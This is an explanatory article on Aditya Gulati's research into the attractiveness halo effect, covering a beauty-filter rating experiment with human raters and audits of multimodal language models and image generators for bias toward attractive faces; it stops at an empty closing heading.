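# Aditya Gulati: research on attractiveness bias in people and AI systems

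## Who is Aditya Gulati, and how did he come to study AI and human perception?

Aditya Gulati is a computer scientist at ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain. He studies how cognitive biases affect people's use of AI, and how the same biases appear in AI systems. Most of his published work concerns facial attractiveness. It includes a 2024 experiment in which 2,748 people rated faces with and without a beauty filter, and later tests of whether AI models favour attractive faces. He finished his doctorate in December 2025 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. He now works mainly on why people trust chatbots.

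A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from rational judgement. The one Gulati has studied most is the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good traits such as intelligence or trustworthiness. This effect is one cause of lookism, the preferential treatment of people because of their physical appearance. For example, an employer who assumes a handsome applicant is clever may hire him for that reason. Gulati's experiment used a beauty filter, which is software that alters an image of a face to make the person look more attractive but still recognisable. The filter changes the skin tone, eyes, eyelashes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips, as Gulati and Oliver (2024) explain in *When beauty filters reality*.

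ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers across Europe. In *On Human and Algorithmic Biases*, Oliver (2025) counted 41 local units in 17 European countries and Israel. The Alicante unit was the first in Spain and the only one created as an independent non-profit foundation. Its researchers model human behaviour, build systems that interact with people, and work on ethical problems such as discrimination and manipulation by algorithms. Gulati's research involves all three areas.

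### Early research in Bangalore, Ulm and Pittsburgh

Gulati studied computer science at the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore (IIIT Bangalore) from 2016 to 2021, on an integrated bachelor's and master's course. From 2018 he also worked in its Multimodal Perception Lab under Dinesh Babu Jayagopi. One project there was a program that learned from labelled examples to judge how persuasive a video is, then applied what it had learned to a related set of unlabelled videos.

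In 2019 Gulati went to Ulm University on a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service. He worked there under Heiko Neumann on a motion detector modelled on the visual cortex. One layer of artificial cells measured motion in a sequence of images, and a second combined those measurements to estimate the speed and direction of movement at every point. His first two papers stayed close to the idea of improving machines by borrowing from the brain, but they were about decision-making rather than vision.

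Gulati wrote the earlier paper, *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making* (2020), with Sarthak Soni and Shrisha Rao in Bangalore. It starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). AI researchers had already borrowed this distinction, but they usually gave a whole task to one system. The three asked how a machine might switch between the two mid-task. They added a "System 0" that quickly assesses the situation at each decision and hands control to System 1 or System 2.

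They tested it on a modified version of Pac-Man, with 65 pieces of food and two ghosts that headed for the player 80% of the time and otherwise moved at random. System 1 was a program that had learned from rewards over a short training run. It won 10% of 2,000 games and took about a tenth of a second per game. System 2 was a search program that examined possible moves before acting. It won 36% but took 2.7 seconds per game. The best System 0 used System 2 when a ghost was near and System 1 the rest of the time. It won 44% of its games and took 1.9 seconds on average, beating System 2 on both measures. The opposite rule won 18%.

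Gulati presented the work in 2021 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. The demonstration was modest, since he and his co-authors chose players to imitate fast and slow thinking rather than to play Pac-Man well, and wrote the switching rules by hand. They left open how a machine should learn when to switch in a setting where danger is harder to detect than in Pac-Man.

In 2020 and 2021, as part of his master's thesis, Gulati also worked with Cleotilde Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon University's Dynamic Decision Making Lab in Pittsburgh. The programs there had to behave as people do, mistakes included, whereas the Pac-Man program had to win. In *Task Complexity and Performance in Individuals and Groups Without Communication* (2021), Gulati, Nguyen and Gonzalez simulated groups searching for victims in a burning building when their members cannot talk to each other. The US Defense Advanced Research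 Projects Agency funded the work.

Each simulated rescuer, or agent, stored its experiences as a situation, the action it took and the payoff that followed. To choose a move, it estimated the value of every available action *a* in its present situation *s* as

V(s, a) = Σ pᵢ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the payoff of a remembered experience and pᵢ the probability of recalling it. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to recall and so weigh more. The agent then took the action with the highest value. Agents worked alone or in groups of three or six, over 50 rounds, on three maps with two, four or six obstacles.

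The researchers compared the lone agents with 149 people who had done the task by themselves. The people did better, largely because they explored more of the building. Both people and agents did worst on the middle map, which had four obstacles, so the number of obstacles was a poor measure of difficulty. Victims on that map were harder to reach, and groups first rescued one around the 20th round on average, compared with about the 10th on the other maps.

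Larger groups collected more points in total, but each member scored less than an agent working alone because teammates searched the same areas. This overlap shrank each round, even though the agents exchanged no messages. The study had human data only from individuals, so the group results are predictions about people that it could not test.

### The doctorate in Alicante

Gulati began his doctorate in 2022 and set out its theme in a talk at the University of Alicante that February. In *AI and Human Biases*, Gulati (2022) described a cinema customer who compares popcorn prices and leaves pleased with his bargain, though he probably bought something he never wanted. Behavioural economists understand such pricing tricks well, but Gulati argued that AI designers had made little use of this knowledge, even though their systems now work alongside people who fall for the tricks.

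He had three supervisors. Nuria Oliver, the co-founder and director of ELLIS Alicante, builds computational models of human behaviour and has co-written nearly all his papers since. Bruno Lepri works on computational social science, the study of social behaviour through large datasets, at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, northern Italy. Miguel Ángel Lozano, of the University of Alicante, has a background in computer vision and pattern recognition. Funding for the work came from the regional government of Valencia, the Banc Sabadell Foundation, the chipmaker Intel and two European Union research projects, ELIAS and ELISE.

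Gulati was a visiting researcher at Lepri's institute in 2023 and 2024, with one three-month stay beginning on 1 May 2024. By his own account, he conceived and completed a position paper on lookism in computer vision during the visit and laid the groundwork for his tests of multimodal large language models, which take both images and text as input. Through the visit, Moreno D'Incà and Nicu Sebe of the University of Trento also joined those tests as co-authors.

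Other collaborators joined for particular projects. Marina Martínez-Garcia and Daniel Fernández worked on the beauty-filter experiment. Miriam Doh led the studies of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a written description. She worked on these first with Matei Mancas and later with Corinna Canali. In 2026 Gulati also published with Mengting Wei and Guoying Zhao on how emotion words change the age and gender of generated faces, and with Erik Derner, Dalibor Kučera and Ayoub Bagheri on the conversational style of chatbots.

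Gulati's thesis, *Judging Books by Their Cover* (2025), draws on five papers. It starts with a general framework of cognitive biases, then narrows to the attractiveness halo effect in people, and finally looks for the same effect in AI models that judge or generate faces. The beauty-filter experiment produced AHEAD, a dataset of 462 faces, each with and without a filter, along with people's ratings. Gulati later showed the same faces to AI models and used them to retrain a program that classifies gender.

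Gulati was looking for what he calls algorithmic lookism, which is lookism by an algorithm that judges or generates faces. In his thesis, he also makes the larger claim that AI systems can amplify human biases as well as inherit them. This is harder to establish because it requires comparing the size of a bias in people with its size in a model.

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Rita Cucchiara, a computer vision specialist, reviewed the thesis as outside experts. Their fields suit the thesis, which is half psychology experiment and half software audit. Gulati defended it on 12 December 2025, and ELLIS Alicante celebrates its "first theses" in its *2025 Annual Report*.

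### BIASeD: a map of human biases for AI designers

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), the first paper of Gulati's doctorate, sorts 20 cognitive biases by the stage of human decision-making at which they arise, four to a stage. Psychologists have described roughly 200 such biases, and AI designers need to know which of them matter and where. The paper contains no experiment. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues presented it at a symposium on cognitive theories in AI in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2022. The examples below come from the later version in the thesis.

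| Stage | Where judgement goes astray | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The form of the information sways people | *Framing effect*: a treatment with a "90% survival rate" attracts more patients than one with a "10% mortality rate" |
| Interpretation | People draw the wrong inference from what they know | *Base rate fallacy*: people take a shy, careful stranger for a librarian, though salespeople are far more common |
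| Value attribution | People assign a worth that the facts do not support | *IKEA effect*: people prize furniture they put together themselves above the same piece ready-made |
| Recall | Memory distorts what happened | *Peak-end rule*: patients think better of a painful procedure if it ends gently, even if it lasts longer |
| Decision | Habit or a shortcut settles the choice | *Status quo bias*: staff cling to an outdated program when a more efficient one is on offer |

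Earlier classifications mostly served a single field, such as medicine, tourism or fire evacuation, or grouped biases by their supposed psychological cause. Gulati and colleagues rejected sorting by cause because psychologists have no agreed theory of where biases come from. Sorting by stage is also more practical, since a designer writing the explanation screen of a medical program can look up presentation biases without first deciding what causes them.

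The paper considers AI as something people perceive and react to (such as a chatbot), as an assistant that helps them decide, and as an observer that models their behaviour and gives feedback. It proposes research on whether people show the same biases towards machines as towards each other, on computer models that could detect a bias from someone's behaviour, and on whether biases might be useful in AI.

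This last proposal leads to the paper's most unusual claim, that AI systems may sometimes need to replicate human biases. The main evidence is a spam filter by Hidetaka Taniguchi and colleagues, who built two human habits of inference into it. These were symmetry, which means inferring "if B then A" from "if A then B", and mutual exclusivity, which means assuming that a thing with one name does not also have another. Both are logical errors, yet the filter did better than rival methods when it had only a small and lopsided set of emails to learn from, which shows that a shortcut can make up for missing data. But the result covers only one kind of task with little data, and it gives little reason to expect that, say, a hiring program would benefit from a halo effect.

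A second way to use biases is to design around the ones users already have. Gulati cites an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people often ignore a machine's explanations and fall back on rules of thumb about when to trust it. Design features that made users stop and think improved their decisions. Sellers can use the same knowledge. In the 2022 paper, Gulati and his co-authors ask whether AI could learn to spot decoys, inferior options that make another option look like a bargain, or to place them. They wanted to move "from manipulation to collaboration". Gulati discusses the danger further in his thesis, warning that systems built on knowledge of bias could put commercial or institutional interests ahead of the user's. He calls for transparency and ethical frameworks but does not settle who would decide when help has become manipulation.

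In the thesis, Gulati kept the five stages and the original 20 biases, and placed well over a hundred more biases in the scheme. He added everyday examples and a discussion of what each stage means for design, and replaced the research areas with six broader challenges. He also explained that he had chosen the original 20 biases for their relevance to AI, their variety, and how often other scholars had cited the work that introduced each one.

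The citation counts deserve some caution because a single 1974 article by Amos Tversky and Kahneman supplies the same figure, 54,605, for the anchoring effect, the gambler's fallacy, the availability bias and others. That figure reflects the article's fame more than the strength of any one bias. Gulati treats the counts as a rough guide, and admits that many biases would fit under more than one heading. Neither version of the framework has been tested to see whether designers who use it build better systems.

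### Errors or useful shortcuts?

Scholars of bounded rationality, which studies how people decide with limited time and knowledge, have long objected to treating many so-called biases as faults. They regard these as heuristics, quick rules that serve people well in the conditions they usually face. Those who see the biases as errors tend to favour "nudging", or arranging a choice so that people drift towards the better option. Others, who see useful rules, find nudging paternalistic and prefer "boosting", which means teaching people to decide well for themselves.

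Gulati does not take sides. He replies that both camps agree people judge in predictable ways, and that these patterns are what an AI designer needs to know about. He still uses "cognitive bias" as shorthand but acknowledges that the term is contested.

The reply is good enough for prediction, because a program can use the pattern to anticipate what a user will do, whatever the pattern is called. It works less well when the program is supposed to correct the user, because somebody then has to decide whether the pattern is a mistake. This is hard to decide for the take-the-best heuristic, which is part of the framework. A person using it chooses between two options on the first clue that separates them and ignores the rest. That can be a sensible way to save effort, but it can also be careless when the decision is important, such as which university to attend.

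The attractiveness halo effect, one of the value-attribution biases, is easier to classify as an error. Gulati cites research that finds no link between attractiveness and measurable traits such as intelligence, so a person who infers one from the other is using an uninformative clue. He also notes that other studies report a correlation between attractiveness and health, which has led to doubts about whether lookism should count as a bias.

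He gives three reasons for devoting the rest of the thesis to this effect. Psychologists have documented it thoroughly since the early 1970s, which provided a firm base for new methods. Beauty filters had made it more relevant, since people now form many of their impressions of each other from altered pictures on social media. It also raises a question of fairness that AI researchers had mostly overlooked while studying gender and race. A system that has learned the same bias could disadvantage less attractive people in hiring, education, criminal sentencing or medical diagnosis.

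## Do beauty filters change how people judge a person's character?

Gulati measured the attractiveness halo effect in people before looking for it in AI systems. After fifty years of research, psychologists had still not settled whether making the same person more attractive changes what others think of their character. Most experiments had compared attractive people with less attractive ones, who may also differ in other ways. A stricter test compares two versions of the same person, but few researchers had tried this, and they had mostly used make-up, or better clothes and lighting.

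*What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) cites three such studies in which people judged the improved version more favourably and two in which they did not. The samples were small, and the raters were mainly male students judging a handful of women. Make-up was also poorly suited to a larger study because it takes time and skill to apply and many cultures accept it less readily on men.

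Psychologists also disagreed about whether the halo effect depends on who is judging whom. Karen Dion and colleagues found in a classic 1972 experiment that it did not depend on the rater's gender, but later researchers reported a stronger effect when people rated the opposite sex. Evidence on whether the effect holds across ethnic groups was mixed too. Beauty filters made it possible to study these questions together, because software can alter hundreds of faces, including men's, in the same way.

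### How the experiment worked

The team chose 462 faces from two research databases of photographs. The Chicago Face Database supplied 300, with 25 men and 25 women from each of six ethnic groups. It contains few older people, so the team took the other 162 faces from FACES. These were all of white people, divided equally between young, middle-aged and older adults. Within each group, the team used the databases' attractiveness ratings to pick faces from across the range. Everyone had a neutral expression.

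The researchers then ran every photograph through a filter from a selfie app with more than 500 million downloads. This gave them the 924 images in AHEAD, the Attractiveness Halo Effect Attribution Dataset.

The raters were 2,748 adults, almost equally split between men and women, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each rater saw ten different people, five with the filter and five without. Nobody told them about the filter. They followed their "gut feeling" and scored each face from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) on attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability, happiness, femininity and how unusual the person looked.

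Each image received about 30 ratings, and the main analysis used the median (middle) rating. The researchers had publicly registered the study in advance as *The Beauty Survey* (2023).

No rater saw both versions of a face, so nobody could guess the study's purpose by spotting the alteration. But this also means the data cannot show how any one rater's opinion of a person would change.

### Filtered faces scored higher on every trait

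The filter raised the attractiveness score of 444 of the 462 faces (96.1%), and the other 18 scores stayed the same. The average score rose from 3.57 to 5.01. About 17% of the faces scored 5 or more before filtering, compared with about 75% afterwards. Women gained a little more than men, and middle-aged people more than young ones.

Ethnicity had no significant effect on attractiveness ratings or on how much the filter raised them. This may be partly because the team asked raters to judge each person against others of the same race and gender.

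The least attractive faces gained the most. Part of this pattern could be chance, because a face that happens to score low the first time will tend to score higher the next time. But the scores also bunched closer together after filtering, which chance alone would not explain.

Scores for all four character traits also rose, though some faces scored lower. Based on the published figures, the average gains were about 0.75 points each for sociability and happiness, just under 0.5 points for intelligence, and 0.3 points for trustworthiness. This is the study's best evidence for a halo effect, because the same people appeared in both sets of pictures.

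The filter also made people look nearly six years younger on average, and eleven years younger if they were middle-aged, so the results don't quite prove that attractiveness alone changed the trait ratings. Gulati and colleagues reply that apparent age explained very little of the variation in those ratings, while attractiveness explained much more.

That deals with age, but the filter also reshapes the eyes and lips, which could make a neutral face look more cheerful. Based on the ratings of unfiltered faces, the average rise in attractiveness should have raised happiness ratings by about 0.56 points, but they rose by about 0.75. Some of the increase may therefore come from a change of expression and not from a halo effect.

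### Why looks mattered less for intelligence after filtering

To measure the strength of the halo effect, the team fitted a straight line to the scores for each trait:

trait = b₀ + b₁ × attractiveness

Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the slope, the number of points the trait rises for each extra point of attractiveness. R² is the share of the differences in the trait between faces that attractiveness accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

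| Trait | Slope, original faces | Slope, filtered faces | R², original faces | R², filtered faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.327 | 0.036 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.363 | 0.321 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.261 | 0.186 |

If one unfiltered face scores 3 for attractiveness and another scores 5, the line predicts that raters will score the second 0.60 points higher for intelligence (2 × 0.30). For two filtered faces with the same attractiveness scores, the predicted difference is 0.24 points (2 × 0.12). For sociability, the difference hardly changes, from 0.78 to 0.76. The filter made people look more intelligent overall, but the most attractive filtered faces had a smaller lead in intelligence scores.

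The researchers attribute this to a saturation effect, in which extra attractiveness adds less and less once a face is attractive. In Dolan's *Filtered faces, filtered judgments* (2025), an article on a psychology news site, Gulati said, for example, that an increase in attractiveness from 5 to 6 raised perceived intelligence less than an increase from 2 to 3.

The team checked the idea by looking separately at the 79 faces that had scored at least 5 before filtering. The filter made these faces even more attractive, and raters found them happier and more sociable, but not significantly more intelligent or trustworthy. The other 383 faces were rated higher on every trait. The check is limited because there were few attractive faces and the filter increased their attractiveness less, so any gain in perceived intelligence would have been small and hard to detect.

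A second check compared slopes within the unfiltered ratings. The slope for intelligence was 77% lower in the more attractive half than in the less attractive half. The slope for sociability was 60% lower, although Gulati told Dolan that sociability had no such limit. Saturation therefore seems to affect every trait to some degree, and intelligence the most.

Saturation might also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In 1980, Timmerman and Hewitt showed people photographs of two models from *Cosmopolitan* magazine before and after professional make-up. The make-up made the women more attractive but did not change judgements of their intelligence or other traits. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the models were already so attractive that making them more so could do little to improve those judgements. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and an experiment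 with only two faces could miss a real effect for many other reasons.

### Did raters think women less intelligent?

Raters found women more attractive than men, with and without the filter, but judged them less intelligent. The researchers report that the filter widened the gap in perceived intelligence. This finding is reflected in the title of an earlier conference version, *What is beautiful is still good, especially if you are man* (2024). Gulati told Dolan that the effect of gender was "possibly the most interesting and surprising result". He concluded that a stereotype about women had outweighed the halo effect.

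The gap in perceived intelligence appeared only in an analysis that used every individual rating and accounted for how attractive and how old the rater thought each person was. In effect, raters judged a man to be more intelligent than a woman they found equally attractive. When the team compared median scores instead, they found no significant difference between men's and women's faces, before or after filtering, although men's scores rose slightly more with the filter.

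The two results are compatible because raters found women more attractive on the whole, which would have raised their intelligence scores and hidden the gap in the medians. More precisely, women were rated less intelligent than equally attractive men. The effect was small, since the gender of the face explained almost none of the variation in ratings. It is also hard to interpret because raters were told to compare each person with others of the same gender. Raters who followed that instruction strictly had no reason to score women lower as a group, so the gap may mean that the stereotype persisted despite the instruction, or that people applied the instruction unevenly.

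Whether the gap widened is more doubtful. People may not treat the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, so in the second analysis the researchers estimated the real distances between points on the scale. They did this separately for filtered and unfiltered faces, and they warn that scores on the two scales are hard to compare directly. The same problem affects their statement that men found women less intelligent after filtering.

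The Royal Society nevertheless included that statement in its media release, which Scimex carried along with the overall rise in intelligence ratings. Some of the press did not distinguish the overall rise from the finding about women. PetaPixel's headline, *Beauty Filters Make People Seem Less Intelligent in Photos, Study Reveals* (2024), reverses the main result. Digital Camera World's *Do AI beauty filters also affect how intelligent you think people are?* separates the two findings. On his *News & Updates* page, Gulati counts more than 40 international outlets that covered the study.

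Before filtering, both men and women rated women's faces as more trustworthy than men's. After filtering, male raters no longer saw a difference.

### Could filters make judgements fairer?

Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect for intelligence and trustworthiness. In his thesis, Gulati describes filters as a "democratization of beauty". He argues that people who do not naturally meet beauty standards may face less discrimination if anyone can look attractive online.

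The filter left raters with smaller differences in looks to react to, but this explains only a little of the weaker link between attractiveness and perceived intelligence. The filter helped the least attractive people most and narrowed the spread of attractiveness scores, with the variance falling from 0.83 to 0.60. With the slope unchanged at 0.30, this narrowing would have lowered R² from 0.33 to about 0.26, but the actual R² was 0.04. The researchers also conclude that the general rise in attractiveness mattered more than the narrower spread.

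A weaker link with attractiveness does not make the judgements fair, because raters were still guessing strangers' intelligence from their faces. Attractiveness predicted those guesses less well after filtering, but the published figures imply that the guesses varied about as much from face to face as before. For sociability, the link with attractiveness was almost as strong as it had been without filters.

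The levelling would also require nearly everyone to use a filter. About 80% of the raters said they never used filters on pictures they posted, while a survey the researchers cite found that 90% of women aged 18 to 30 used them. When only some people use filters, the experiment suggests they gain an advantage over those who don't. Heavy use might also change what people find attractive, and a single session of ten faces cannot show whether the benefit would last.

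The researchers cite studies linking frequent filter use to anxiety, depression, low self-esteem and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. They also worry about authenticity, especially when people make decisions based on pictures they do not know are altered. In a press release from ELLIS Alicante (2024), Gulati called for "regulatory guidelines and public awareness" around such technology.

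Given these problems, the case for filters as a remedy is weak. They are more convincing as a research tool.

### How far the findings apply

About 83% of the raters were white, and 94% lived in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. Gulati acknowledged to Dolan that the results mainly represent perceptions in the Global North.

Other research suggests that the basic halo effect extends beyond those countries. Batres and Shiramizu (2023) found that attractiveness was associated with most of the desirable personality traits they studied across 45 countries. In *Halo effect of faces and bodies* (2024), Kordsmeyer, Freund and colleagues asked 123 Germans and 100 Japanese to judge photographs and body scans of 165 German men, and found mostly consistent results between the two groups. Neither study tested whether filters weaken the effect.

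There is less agreement about trustworthiness. In a 2023 experiment with men's profiles on the dating app Tinder, Appel and colleagues found that beauty filters made the men seem more attractive to women but less trustworthy. Gulati's raters saw plain portraits and had no reason to suspect they had been altered, whereas people looking at dating profiles may be more alert to alterations. The team did not test whether knowing about the filter would change the ratings.

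PsyPost's *The beautiful is moral stereotype may be an illusion* describes research in which people judged attractive strangers to be more moral, but the effect disappeared once the researchers took account of how much participants liked each person. Looks may still matter, because people may like attractive strangers more and think better of them as a result. Gulati and colleagues did not ask their raters about liking, so their data cannot separate its role in the halo effect from that of attractiveness.

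The experiment also used a single filter, although the researchers cite earlier work showing that popular filters make similar changes. Participants gave their first impressions of still photographs, and a conversation would give them much more to judge by. All four character traits were desirable because the team feared that mixing in negative traits would confuse raters. Other studies have found that people consider attractive individuals vainer and more materialistic, so a filter may make someone seem worse in ways this experiment could not detect.

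The ratings and analysis code are public, in a 2024 deposit also called *The Beauty Survey*, and the original photographs are available from the two databases. The team can't share the filtered photographs under its agreement with the app's provider, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, or to run new tests on AI models as Gulati later did, has to create a new set of filtered faces.

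## Do AI systems favour attractive faces?

The AI systems Gulati tested usually favoured attractive faces, but the size of the bias depended on the trait and on who was in the picture. Multimodal large language models described people more favourably after a beauty filter altered their photographs. A text-to-image model tended to give people with good qualities the same look as people it had been told to make attractive, unless they were white. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models.

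Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) introduced the term "algorithmic lookism" for attractiveness bias in AI systems in the workshop paper *Lookism*, before Gulati had measured it. If the people who label a system's training pictures show the halo effect, the system could learn the bias from them. The bias might then appear when the system judges or generates a face.

The paper's own evidence was a handful of portraits by the image generator DALL-E 3 of an intelligent person, an unintelligent one, a very competent one and a very incompetent one. These pictures can illustrate a bias, but they are too few to show how common it is.

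Measuring this bias was difficult because people disagree about beauty. Asking models to rate each face's attractiveness did not solve the problem, because in early trials they gave nearly everyone extremely high scores. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) has since reported that multimodal models systematically overrate attractiveness. AHEAD avoided the problem because human raters had already found almost all of its faces more attractive with the filter than without.

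### How the team tested models that judge faces

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed all 924 AHEAD images to seven multimodal models that anyone can download and run: Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek, Molmo, Qwen2, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5. For each image, each model had to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as "confident" or "insecure".

There were 91 of these choices, or scenarios. Thirty-nine were pairs of jobs, such as doctor or nurse, and 11 were about conditions, such as being rich or poor. The other 41 were mostly about traits, and 33 of those paired a good trait with a bad one. The researchers used these 33 to look for the attractiveness halo effect.

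The order of the options can sway a model's answer, so the team worded each question in four ways, varying the order of the two descriptions and of the letters in the instruction to answer "(a) or (b)". They ran each version three times with different random seeds, the numbers that control chance variation in a model's answers. This gave 12 answers per image in each scenario, and the whole experiment took about seven million prompts.

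In every scenario the researchers marked one option as the stereotyped choice, which was the good trait in the 33 pairs. An image's score is

φ = number of stereotyped answers ÷ 12

so a face that a model calls "confident" nine times out of 12 scores 0.75. The team then compared the scores of the original faces with those of the filtered ones. They counted an attractiveness bias wherever a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). At that threshold, chance alone would produce about one false alarm per model across the 91 scenarios.

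### The filter changed most answers

The models showed an attractiveness bias in 83.8% of scenarios on average, ranging from 79.1% for Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek. The bias was common in jobs where looks might matter, such as model or news anchor (91.1%), but it also appeared in 73.7% of the job pairs chosen for their gender stereotypes. In the 33 pairs of good and bad traits, the average was 92.6%.

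The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 86.2% and 94.8%, and Gulati's thesis contains the same mismatch. The results for individual traits, which Gulati and colleagues published in an extended version, explain the mismatch in the second figure. Seven models and 33 trait pairs make 231 tests, of which 214 (92.6%) meet the stated threshold of p < 0.01 and 219 (94.8%) meet a looser one of p < 0.05. The abstract's halo figure therefore fits the looser threshold, and the lower figures match the published method.

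The 92.6% figure slightly overstates the halo effect, because in four of the 214 significant tests the filter made the model less likely to choose the good trait. DeepSeek, for example, called filtered faces "honest" rather than "sleazy" a little less often. The other 210, or 90.9% of all tests, were significant in the expected direction.

These percentages also depend on which traits the team chose. For many of the pairs, the researchers chose words closely associated with "attractive" or "unattractive" in earlier datasets, because these seemed most likely to reveal a bias. The results show that the bias is easy to find, but not how often it would affect a random question about a person.

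### How large was the effect?

A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. Phi 3.5's average score for calling faces "accepting" rather than "racist" was 1.00 for the filtered faces and 0.99 for the originals, and this counts as a bias. The average change in score, available from the extended results, is a better measure. The table shows this change for six of the trait pairs, averaged across the seven models.

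| Trait pair | Original faces | Filtered faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or insecure | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 |
| Professional or amateur | 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.30 |
| Happy or sad | 0.13 | 0.34 | +0.21 |
| Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 0.63 | 0.79 | +0.16 |
| Honest or sleazy | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| Obedient or unruly | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Across all 33 pairs, the filter raised the score by about 0.16, or roughly two answers in 12. For confidence, the increase was more than four in 12. An effect of that size could matter if an employer used such a model to screen photographs or video interviews. Some of the smallest changes came from pairs with an extreme alternative, such as "racist" or "raging". The models seldom chose these words for anyone, so the filter had little room to improve the score.

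The experiment can't show whether the models amplify the human bias, because the human raters gave scores while the models had to choose between "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy".

### A stronger bias for women's faces

In all seven models, the filter affected answers about women more than answers about men. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models place more weight on looks when judging women. That is a reasonable reading, but in the human study the filter also raised women's attractiveness ratings slightly more than men's, so some of the gap may reflect a bigger change in the women's pictures.

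The models' choices also reflected gender stereotypes. Gemma chose "chemical engineer" over "pharmacist" 93% of the time for men and 50% for women. Choices differed between men and women in 93.2% of the gender-stereotyped job pairs, and the differences always followed the stereotype. In five of the seven models, gender bias across all the scenarios was stronger when the faces were filtered.

Race bias was in the opposite direction in some models and was weaker with filtered faces. The researchers suggest that beauty filters make people of different races look more alike. The attractiveness bias was weakest for Asian and Black faces.

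The paper also describes attractiveness as comparable in importance to gender, age and race, which affected 76%, 69% and 62% of scenarios respectively. This comparison is weak because it counts how many scenarios showed a difference and ignores how big the differences were. The tests for age and race were also less likely to detect small effects than the attractiveness test, which used all 924 images. They used 324 and 600 images respectively, because each drew on only one of the two source databases.

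### Objections to the test

The models had no neutral option. Someone who asks an AI system about a job applicant would not normally ask for a one-letter answer on whether the person is honest, and a model might decline to give one. Gulati and colleagues reply that these are general-purpose models whose users expect an answer, and that any bias will appear whether or not the developers intended such questions. They add that neutral answers would have made the bias harder to measure.

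This justifies using forced choice to find the direction of a model's bias, but it does not show how much that bias would affect a real decision, in which the model would also have a CV or an interview to consider. The team tried only one basic wording of each question and left the effect of other prompts to future research.

A more serious problem is that the filter also made people look younger, although the paper describes each pair of images as differing only in attractiveness, "with minimal confounds". The researchers use this change in apparent age to explain why age bias sometimes weakened after filtering. In the human study, their reply to this problem was that apparent age mattered little, but that does not necessarily hold for models, whose responses varied with age in most scenarios.

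As with the human raters, a more cheerful expression may also explain some of the change. *StylisticBias*, a newer test of six multimodal models, is better suited to separating such causes. Its creators generated 500 realistic faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one visual feature at a time. They conclude that a few visual cues account for most of the social bias they measured.

The models in *Beauty and the Bias* were also small, with 4 billion to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they are now dated. The team had little choice, because the owners of the original photographs forbid sending them to models that run on a company's servers. GPT-4, the best-known such model at the time, also often refused to answer questions about a single face. Gulati and colleagues point out that the pattern was consistent across seven models from different developers.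 A quirk of one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result is weak evidence about the much larger commercial systems that most people use in late 2026.

### Do image generators make good people attractive?

In the studies that Doh led, the researchers told a model what kind of person to draw and looked at the face it produced. For *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) made 13,200 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model. Each prompt asked for a "front photo" of an Asian, Black or white man or woman, usually with one of ten descriptions: attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy and their opposites. They made 200 images for every combination, including a neutral set with no description.

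To compare the faces, the team used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They averaged the lists for each group of 200 faces and measured the distance between the averages. For instance, they could compare "intelligent" Black women with both "attractive" and "unattractive" Black women. The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

distance to "unattractive" − distance to "attractive"

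A positive result means that the "intelligent" faces look more like the attractive ones. For example, if the two distances were 5 and 3, the result would be 2.

Faces with good traits were generally closer to the attractive faces, and faces with bad traits to the unattractive ones. The pattern was strongest for Asian and Black women. It was weaker among men, and clearest there for Asian faces.

White faces were an exception. White women generated with good traits were closer to the "unattractive" faces, and the results for white men were inconsistent. Doh and colleagues note that the white faces were more varied, and suggest that the model may have learned from a narrower range of pictures of other groups. If so, the link between good traits and attractiveness may partly come from a lack of variety. A model with only a few ways of drawing a Black woman could use the same flattering portrait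 for "intelligent", "happy" and "attractive".

The measure has other weaknesses. CLIP has biases of its own, and the researchers leave separating these from Stable Diffusion's to future work. The distance also doesn't show why two groups of faces are similar. "Unhappy" and "unattractive" women might be close because both look older and have downturned mouths. The association could then come from a general link between negative words and gloomy faces, though it would still be harmful in an advert or a textbook.

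*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Gulati's 2026 preprint with Wei and Zhao, found that across eight text-to-image models, words for negative emotions produced more faces that looked older, male and white. It suggests that the models learned these associations from the pictures and captions in their training data.

None of this research justifies AI that rates people's looks. Doh and colleagues state that they do not define or measure attractiveness, and that they measure only how the image generator associates the word with other words. In a disclaimer on their later paper, they add that the stereotypes in the images come from the AI systems, not from facts or their own views.

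### Newer image generators

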